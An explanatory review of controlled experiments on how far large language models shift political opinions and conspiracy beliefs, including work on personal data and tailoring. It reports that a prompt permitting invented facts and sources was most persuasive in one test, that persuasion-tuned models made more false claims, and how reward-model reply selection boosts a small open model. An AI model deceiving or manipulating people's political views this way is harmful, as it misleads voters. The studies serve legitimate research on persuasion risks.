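# Experiments on how persuasive large language models are, with and without personal data

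## How persuasion is measured, from Anthropic's 2024 test to current models

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of text and writes replies to what people type. Since 2024, researchers in several countries have run controlled experiments to measure how far such models can shift people's opinions, usually about politics. In some experiments the model receives personal data about its audience, and in others it has only what people tell it. Much of the interest comes from elections, because one program can argue with millions of people at once, and even a small effect per person could add up.

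### The standard experiment

In most of these studies, researchers ask people for an opinion, randomly assign them to a persuasive message or a control group, and then ask for the opinion again. The control group gets no persuasive message and often chats with a model about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end.

In a hypothetical experiment, two hundred people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that their city should close its centre to cars, and the average is 40. Half then chat with a model that argues for the closure, while the other half chat with a model about gardening. Afterwards, the first group averages 49 and the gardening group 42. The persuasive effect is 7 points rather than the full 9 that the first group moved, because the gardening group moved 2 points without hearing any argument for the closure.

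With only 100 people in each group, chance could still explain the whole 7-point difference. If individual answers typically lie about 28 points from the average (the standard deviation), the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points in either direction. With 1,000 people in each group, it shrinks to about 2.5 points, which is why these experiments use samples in the thousands.

A percentage point can mean either one point on a 0–100 agreement scale or, on a yes-or-no question, one person in a hundred. There is no fixed conversion between the two. An average shift of 7 points on the scale might move only 4 people in a hundred from "against" to "for". Some researchers instead divide the shift by the standard deviation of the answers. If that is 28 points, a 7-point shift equals 0.25 standard deviations. This helps when comparing studies that use different scales, but the result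 also depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. If the standard deviation were 14 points, the same shift would equal 0.5.

The choice of control group can change the measured effect considerably. Suppose a third group had chatted with a model that argued for keeping the cars, and had ended at 36. The gap between the two persuaded groups would be 13 points, but the first model moved people by only 7 points compared with the control group, the gardeners. Published studies report both kinds of number, and some report the before-and-after change, which here would be 9 points.

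Experiments also differ in whether participants read a static message, which is a single text they cannot answer, or have a conversation with the model, which replies to what they say. Conversations generally persuade people more. Early studies mostly used static messages.

### Anthropic's test of 2024

In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and colleagues. Earlier studies had found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could write text that was roughly as persuasive as text written by people. Durmus and her colleagues wanted to know whether persuasiveness rises as models improve.

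Anthropic's researchers picked 28 topics, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, on which they expected opinions to be easier to change than on heavily contested issues. Each topic had two opposing claims, making 56 in all. One claim was that emotional AI companions need regulation. For each claim, three participants each wrote a defence of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four different prompts, or instructions. The first prompt asked for a case that would convince a sceptic, the second for the work of an expert persuader who mixes emotional and logical appeals, and the third for convincing logical reasoning. The fourth, the deceptive prompt, allowed the model to invent facts, statistics and sources.

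In Anthropic's 2024 test, 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings.

Scores rose with each generation, among both the small, cheap models and the large ones (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). The human writers still had the highest average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. This does not show that the two were equally persuasive, because a noisy experiment can miss a real difference. The deceptive prompt did best overall. Logic and evidence, whether genuine or made up, worked better than emotional rhetoric.

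As a control, Anthropic's 2024 test had participants read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings barely moved, so people do not simply agree with whatever they have just read. But participants already had firm views on these facts, and the control didn't measure how far their opinions on an unfamiliar policy question would have drifted without any argument. The absolute size of Anthropic's effects is therefore uncertain. The comparison between writers is less affected, because such drift would inflate every score alike. The rating scale was also coarse. One step was worth about 17 points out of 100, and most participants moved by one step or not at all.

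Anthropic listed further limits of its test. The messages were static, and the human writers had no particular training in persuasion. A 2026 contest between models and expert persuaders has since addressed the second limit. Participants stated their opinions right after reading, and the test did not check what they did later. Anthropic also tried using models as judges in place of people, but the models' scores matched human reactions poorly, which is one reason researchers still pay thousands of participants.

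The study is history now. Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, and an amateur essay is no longer a demanding comparison.

### Seven models against campaign advertisements

A tougher test is to compare models with the material campaigns already pay for. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

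The first experiment, in August 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chatbots argued either that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition at state colleges or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. A control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. For the tuition issue, another group watched a 43-second video of a human advocate making the case.

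Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who expressed any support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points over the control group, while the advertisement raised it by 13.5. The researchers had asked the question on a five-point scale, and when that scale is converted to run from 0 to 100, the effects are about 14 and 10 points. The chatbots had the larger effect on both measures, but both effects look bigger on the first.

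In the minimum wage comparison, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from their earlier experiment, reweighted to match the new sample. That gave 5.9 percentage points (again people in a hundred) for the advertisement, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The tuition comparison is more trustworthy but also uneven, because a chat could run for more than eight minutes. In the median conversation with a recorded transcript, the model produced 614 words and the participant 68. The experiment cannot separate the effect of better arguments from that of more time spent hearing them, though a campaign manager may not care about the difference.

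The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and no advertisement. This time the model always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The first and last places are more certain than the middle ones. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude's lead over Grok is well outside the margin of error, but its lead over GPT-5 is not. Claude had also come first in August, with Grok last on most measures.

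Prompting complicates the ranking. Half of the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade. The other half received an "information prompt", which told them to rely on facts and evidence. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had found this to be the best of eight strategies in a large British study.

| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
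| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

*Persuasive effect in percentage points (people in a hundred who took the model's side, compared with the control group), from Chen and colleagues.*

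The information prompt made no clear difference on average across all models, but it made a large difference for GPT. GPT-5 had the highest estimate in the November experiment under the plain prompt and the lowest under the information prompt. A ranking of models therefore partly reflects how well a given instruction suits each model.

Grok 4, the only model in both experiments, scored lower in November, presumably because the participants and the positions it argued had changed. This is a reason not to compare scores directly across experiments, including when judging whether newer models persuade better. Chen and colleagues attribute newer models' persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability, and point out that their earlier test with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between chatbots and human campaign material. That result is consistent with their explanation, but comparing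 different experiments isn't a clean test of it.

To look for reasons, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Opinions moved most when the model urged a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, and least when it directly rebutted the participant. Citing sources and numbers made no measurable difference. These are correlations, and in the first, the causation could easily go the other way, since a model may suggest an action because the participant has already been persuaded. All seven models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

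### What a point of opinion is worth

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the best evidence on how points translate into votes. It reports experiments around three national elections, with 2,306 people in the United States in 2024 and, in 2025, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 0–100 scale, said whom they would vote for, and named the issue that mattered most to them (half of the Americans named a personal quality instead). They then had a short text conversation with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates.

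Accounts differ on whether participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release, they did. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told the American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral, then revealed its instructions in the debriefing.

The candidate experiments had no neutral control group, so the main effect they report is the difference between people who talked to one model and people who talked to the opposing one. On the 0–100 scale, this difference was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. If the two models were equally persuasive, each moved the average American by about 1.5 points and the average Canadian or Pole by about 5.

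Most of the movement came from voters who opposed the candidate, because supporters had little room to move further. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University account, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris in conversations about policy. Waldron reports that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points, while Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* gives more than two points. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about ten points.

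The researchers suspect that the effect was small in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump that a chatbot had little to add. Their smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, a subject most people have heard far less about, fits that guess. It did include neutral chats for comparison. Strong opponents who talked to a model in favour of the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive, on a 0–100 scale, than strong opponents in the control group.

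A referee noted in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* that a person whose rating falls from 100 to 98 would still vote the same way. Asking participants how they would vote addresses that objection. Among Americans, Harris's share of stated votes was 3.1 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris model than with the pro-Trump one, and Trump's share was 2.2 points higher with the pro-Trump model than with the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gaps in Canada were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre.

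David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched candidates. In their replies to the referees, the researchers give that figure for people who initially supported the other candidate. Across all Canadian participants, the before-and-after gain was 5 in 100 for Carney and 7 in 100 for Poilievre. The researchers did not observe actual votes, and they debriefed participants before the election to avoid affecting it.

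Waldron puts the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, give less than one percentage point (one person in a hundred) as a realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice. The fourfold figure favors the chatbots because it uses the more easily persuaded group of voters and the more effective kind of conversation. The researchers told the referees that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the United States, and Rand called the American shift "not a huge effect" in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The advertising figures also come from separate experiments with different participants, and Chen and colleagues object to such comparisons. Their tuition experiment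 tested both formats in one sample, so it is the better guide to whether chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements.

More than a month after the American experiment, 84% of participants answered again. About a third of each person's immediate shift remained, or a quarter if everyone who failed to return is assumed to have gone back to their old view. A third of the original 2.9-point effect is about one point. This estimate relies on the correlation between each person's early and late change, which could be confounded despite random assignment. A simpler test, comparing the two randomized groups again at follow-up, found 26% of the original effect, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample and smaller effect, and their simulations show that the simpler test would often miss a real remaining effect. They may well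 be right, but the evidence that a third of the effect persists is weaker than that claim usually makes it sound.

The researchers told the models to stick to facts, and the models mostly did. To check, the researchers had a search-equipped Perplexity model score the accuracy of each statement from 0 to 100. They had first confirmed that its ratings of 207 news articles agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. The American regression implies a gap of about 35 points in the opening message, narrowing to about 9 by the fourth. The scores reflect more than falsehood, however, since some paragraphs of vague praise, for Harris as well as for Trump, received a zero largely for being one-sided. The researchers found no association between how accurate a conversation was and how far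 it moved people.

The models were much less persuasive when the researchers forbade factual arguments. The gap between the opposing models fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland, on the 0–100 scale. But the same instruction also banned critical thinking and reason-based persuasion, and a referee complained that it read as "extremely lobotomizing". Chen and colleagues similarly caution that a model under such a ban may perform worse overall. They found that extra emphasis on facts made Claude more persuasive and GPT less so, which leaves open how much of a chatbot's persuasiveness comes from the facts themselves.

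## Does knowing about the person make a model more persuasive?

Political campaigns have long tried to fit their messages to the voter, and a language model can do this for every individual at almost no cost. Fitting an argument to facts about a person, such as age, politics or personality, is called personalization, or usually microtargeting in political messaging. Whether personalization makes a model more persuasive is a separate question from whether models are persuasive at all, though people often confuse the two.

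### The debate experiment and its correction

Much of the confusion surrounds an experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans for 600 timed online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, then argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion and lasted about ten minutes. Participants then rated the proposition again.

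The baseline was a debate against a human who knew none of the six facts. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the facts (an odds ratio of 1.812). The odds were 21.9% higher than the baseline for GPT-4 without the facts and 15.7% lower for humans with them, but chance could explain either difference.

Salvi and colleagues also express the main result as a percentage, reporting that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This percentage comes from the odds of 1.812 to 1, since 1.812 / (1.812 + 1) is 0.644. If the two were equally persuasive, the odds would be 1 to 1, or 50%.

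The 64.4% figure leaves out ties, where the two opponents were equally persuasive, and ties can easily happen on a five-point scale. If 60 of 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win about 26 and lose about 14. The figure is also not the share of people who changed their minds. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with the facts moved people 0.36 points further than the baseline on the 1–5 scale, equal to 9 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that gap arose because the human debaters did badly. In every other condition, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue.

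Isolating the effect of the personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, which none of these figures does. The original article reported that this difference was also significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). In the corrected analysis, personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the results) from −2.9% to +127.6%. This difference is not significant by the usual standard (P = 0.07).

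GPT-4's advantage over the human baseline was statistically significant when it had facts about the person and not when it lacked them, but this does not show that the facts helped. The estimated advantage was positive in both cases, with an interval of +26.0% to +160.7% with the facts and −16.2% to +77.3% without them. A true advantage of 50% in both cases would fit inside both intervals, and the facts would then have added nothing.

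The correction leaves open whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The interval includes both a slight loss and a doubling of the odds, and 150 debates per condition were too few to narrow it. The results still show that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than ordinary people arguing under time pressure. The corrected article also still claims that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. That claim requires evidence that the facts helped GPT-4 more than they helped people, and it is not yet clear that they helped GPT-4 at all. The researchers had also been puzzled that GPT-4's writing style looked much the same with and without the facts. They suspected that it raised different issues when it had them, but a small or absent effect would also explain the similarity.

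An early version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), already had an almost identical headline figure, 81.7%, and the same baseline of human debaters. Yet *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) repeats the misreading. It treats 81.2% as the increase "with personalization" and uses it to calculate the number of participants needed. With the corrected 48.7%, the same formula would have given more than twice as many.

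### Tailored messages against untailored ones

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already made this comparison directly, with a much larger sample. Their 8,587 American participants first answered questions on ten personal attributes, including party, ideology, religion and occupation. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words in real time, defending a position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes. Others read one tailored to incorrect attributes or one meant to persuade anybody, and a control group read no message.

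The correctly tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points compared with the control group, the untailored ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12, on a scale built from five questions. The difference between correctly tailored and untailored messages could easily be due to chance, so tailoring may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Each additional personal attribute added 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

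The NATO messages show why experiments need an untailored comparison. The generic message moved people by 8.4 points, compared with 5.6 for messages tailored to the right attributes and 1.0 for messages tailored to the wrong ones. Readers did respond to the tailoring, but a researcher who had compared only the two tailored versions would have wrongly concluded that personalization made the messages more persuasive.

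Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The same argument for a policy may work best for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, and so tailor its messages to the wrong views. Or its training on human ratings may push it towards the most common opinion within each group, so that the tailored messages come across as stereotypes.

In a letter to the journal, the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages, and that simple demographics are no substitute for psychological traits such as personality. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the tailoring was slight. Participants who read a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say that it would appeal most to someone somewhat like themselves. But they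 defended the use of demographics because party, race, age and gender shape political opinions, and because campaigns have such data but generally lack personality profiles. They also repeated that richer data or better models might produce a gain. Their defence works well for campaigns as they currently operate, but it is weaker for a company that holds years of someone's private chats.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits, and tested them on 1,788 participants. Of 33 effects, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were significant. For instance, more extraverted people preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts to one written for quiet people. The preference largely persisted when the researchers disclosed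 that an AI had tailored the text.

However, most of these results are ratings of a message, not changes of opinion, and most compare a matching message with a mismatched one. As with NATO, such a comparison cannot separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one, which Matz and colleagues acknowledge. Their final study, of 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured months earlier, did include generic advertisements. A tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome raised the amount people said they would pay by $117, on a slider that went up to $2,000. For sneakers, the gain was about $5 and not significant.

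Later work suggests that matched messages outperform mismatched ones largely because a bad match makes a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people charity appeals written by GPT-4.5 or by humans, and let them donate a ten-cent bonus. In both experiments, readers found GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored appeals less persuasive than its generic ones, and its correctly tailored appeals no more persuasive than the generic ones. Tailoring did not increase donations in the first experiment. In the second, across human and GPT-4.5 appeals combined, people donated 13.7% of the bonus after tailored appeals and 11.1% after generic ones.

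Tailored messages were again not clearly better than generic ones when Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on political opinions in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. The experiments covered immigration and teachers' political views in the classroom, with more than 1,800 people for each. Every approach moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the opinion scale. The researchers could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so they might have missed a smaller gain from tailoring.

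### The largest test

Detecting a gain of half a point takes a far bigger experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants talked to a model for about nine minutes on average and gave their opinions on a 0–100 scale.

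The researchers personalized these conversations in three ways. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, trained the model on conversations paired with that data and nine demographic and political facts, or used the same data to choose between possible replies. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to the change in opinion (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any study. An average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

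This estimate is the best available, and it shows that personal data helps slightly. But all of the models could respond to what participants typed, so it covers only what information supplied in advance adds to an ordinary conversation. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs rely much more on what people say, since the model rebuts the evidence each person gives. A small gain may be worth having if it costs next to nothing. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, Teeny argues that cheap tailoring has made an "industrialization of influence" possible.

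Other changes made much more difference.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Newer release of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a static message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
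| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

*Gains on the 0–100 agreement scale, from Hackenburg and colleagues.*

The figure for computation is an average across models of very different sizes. In the cleanest comparison, among models that the researchers had all given the same post-training (the further training that shapes a finished model's behaviour), it was slightly higher, at 1.8 points. Among commercial models, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, though the two were probably about the same size. That is more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation, and they attribute the difference to post-training.

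The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to copy the most successful earlier conversations made no clear difference. A second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. For misuse, this matters more than the result on personal data, because people with little computing power could run a strongly persuasive model.

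The advantage of conversation conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' finding that a six-turn exchange was not clearly more persuasive than a single message. Their models and prompts differed, and their study was smaller, but they should have been able to detect a three-point gain. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that between 36% and 42% of the shift from talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

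### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions, including several that adapt to the listener. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing involves listening and exchanging personal experiences. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt, which Chen and colleagues also used, did best, at 10.6 points against 8.3 for the plain instruction.

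To find out why, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation, true or not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Under the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Across all the conditions in the three studies, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

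This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that the number of claims causes the persuasion. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the claims, and an instruction that produces more facts may also change the length or tone of the replies. The correlation across the eight instructions was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-5 also show that the pattern doesn't hold for every model. An experiment that slowed a model to human speed tests the question more directly.

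Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were true, using a version of GPT-4o with web search and comparing a sample of its ratings with those of human fact-checkers. It rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. But what made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The information prompt reduced the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The newer release was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

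The false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and became, if anything, less persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, they found no sign that those with more false claims were more persuasive. In Anthropic's 2024 test, by contrast, the deceptive prompt was the most persuasive, but that test used short static texts. The false claims may have appeared simply because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. Training on successful conversations raised the share of the open models' claims that were accurate by about 5 percentage points and left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged.

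The researchers estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move the average participant by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5. In those conditions the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conditions.

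### Memory over several days

Commercial chatbots increasingly store what users tell them, which gives them more detailed information than six or ten demographic facts. In *Tailored to you*, a September 2026 study from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about the user. The researchers measured closeness, disclosure and willingness to take advice, but not political persuasion.

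Participants felt closer to the model as the days passed, to the same degree in all three groups. At the end, the model suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. Personalization did not change how many impossible suggestions they accepted. Participants whose model had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. That finding was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests, so it needs repeating.

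Weak tailoring, which Teeny and Matz criticized in the earlier study, is unlikely to explain the result here, because participants in both personalized groups clearly noticed that the model knew about them. This may have put them off at first. After the first session, they were less inclined to follow the model's advice than the group with the plain model, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. But the model with a memory had only an instruction to personalize that day, since its memory was still empty, so the wording of that instruction may be responsible rather than any personal data. The gap narrowed over the week. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the model that had a memory, although they did not describe those conversations as any more intimate.

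## Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs, and into them

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that people who believe conspiracy theories had rarely met good enough counter-evidence. Two people who think the moon landing was faked may have quite different reasons, and a general rebuttal can fail to address either person's. A language model can respond to whatever reasons a person gives. Many psychologists instead explain conspiracy theories by the needs they satisfy, such as a sense of control or certainty. On that view, evidence should achieve little because believers want to believe.

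### The 2024 experiments

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and then the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, summarized the theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). One participant, whose conversation appears in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), thought that aliens had visited a Miami mall, because so many police had turned up for what the media called a fight among juveniles. The participant rated this theory 78.

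The model then received the theory, the reasons and the rating, and was instructed to talk the person out of the theory. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. In the Miami case, the model replied that police often send many officers to a crowded place before they know how serious an incident is, and that a video can mislead. The participant asked why the place had been so brightly lit and why nobody was arrested, and the model offered an ordinary explanation for each. The participant's final rating was 12. A control group talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

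Most people who discussed their theory became less certain of it but were still inclined to believe it. According to the original article, belief fell on a 0–100 scale by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. This was about a fifth of participants' initial belief. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

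When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, belief had not risen again. Even if everyone who didn't return had reverted to their old view, the effect would have been 12.7 points. In the political experiments, less than half of the shift remained after about a month. This is a guess, but the difference is possibly because voters keep hearing new arguments about candidates and policies, while someone who has lost their main evidence for a belief about a mall may never hear about it again.

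The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after their conversation. Among the theories they initially believed, average belief fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation and by 3.3 after a neutral one. People who called their chosen theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by 5.8 points, and the interval around that estimate reaches almost to zero.

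A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims, taken from example conversations covering 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. These were a tiny part of all the claims it made. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The model did not significantly reduce belief in these, although there were too few cases to say much more.

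In 2026 *Science*, which published the article, issued a warning to readers about it, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had not applied their screening rules as described, and a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. Their corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, lowers the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 and still shows a fall in belief of about 20%. The exact point estimates may shift slightly, but the main result looks safe. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced it in two of their own experiments.

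### Which ingredient does the work

The debunking model tailors its arguments to the person's actual reasons for their belief, unlike a campaign that targets voters by age and party. It is hard to say how much this tailoring helps, because everyone in the 2024 treatment groups received it.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two ways of tailoring conversations with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Some participants talked to a model that fitted its information to their particular claim, and others to a model that also appealed to their values. Both conversations reduced belief more than a neutral chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly from each other. As with demographic data, tailoring to the kind of person seems to have added little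 once the model was responding to what that person had said.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took the original treatment apart. In an experiment with 1,290 believers, they changed one feature at a time:

- telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds
- presenting the conversation as a debate
- instructing the model to inform rather than persuade
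- cutting the length of its replies roughly in half
- forbidding it to use evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it could still say that the theory was false.

Only banning the model from using evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Belief then fell about 7 points less than in the standard version. The model that merely informed people still lowered belief by 11.6 points. Rand told Nieman Lab in 2024 that instructing the model to skip the rapport-building and present the facts made no difference either.

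Each altered version had between 127 and 164 participants, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a modest loss, so friendliness could still contribute something. Banning the model from reasoning, like banning it from using facts in the election experiments, may also have made it worse in every respect. The result for short replies is still informative. If the number of claims drove persuasion, as the large British study suggests for politics, halving the length of the replies should have made the model less persuasive, unless it made about as many claims in fewer words.

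In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. The message worked about as well as the conversation. In politics, by contrast, conversations beat static messages by about 3 points. This may be because participants here had already written out their case before the model said anything, so even a single message was a reply to them.

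*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, belief fell by about 7 points more than after a neutral chat, roughly half the effect in the earlier 2024 study. It also fell by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than among people who read a static list of the known facts. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, and in those conversations the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution about what was still unknown.

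The smaller effect fits the idea that facts account for most of the persuasion, though the events, samples and models all differed from those of 2024. Evidence that the benefit carries over to later events is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had discussed the shooting with the debunking model were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden (odds ratio 0.48). After the Kirk experiment, a preregistered test found no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church.

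### Does it matter who seems to be arguing?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk to GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points in both groups. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human and 21% suspected an AI, but leaving out those who saw through the cover story did not change the result. This suggests that the effect does not depend on people regarding a machine as impartial, or finding it less embarrassing to admit a mistake to a chatbot than to a person.

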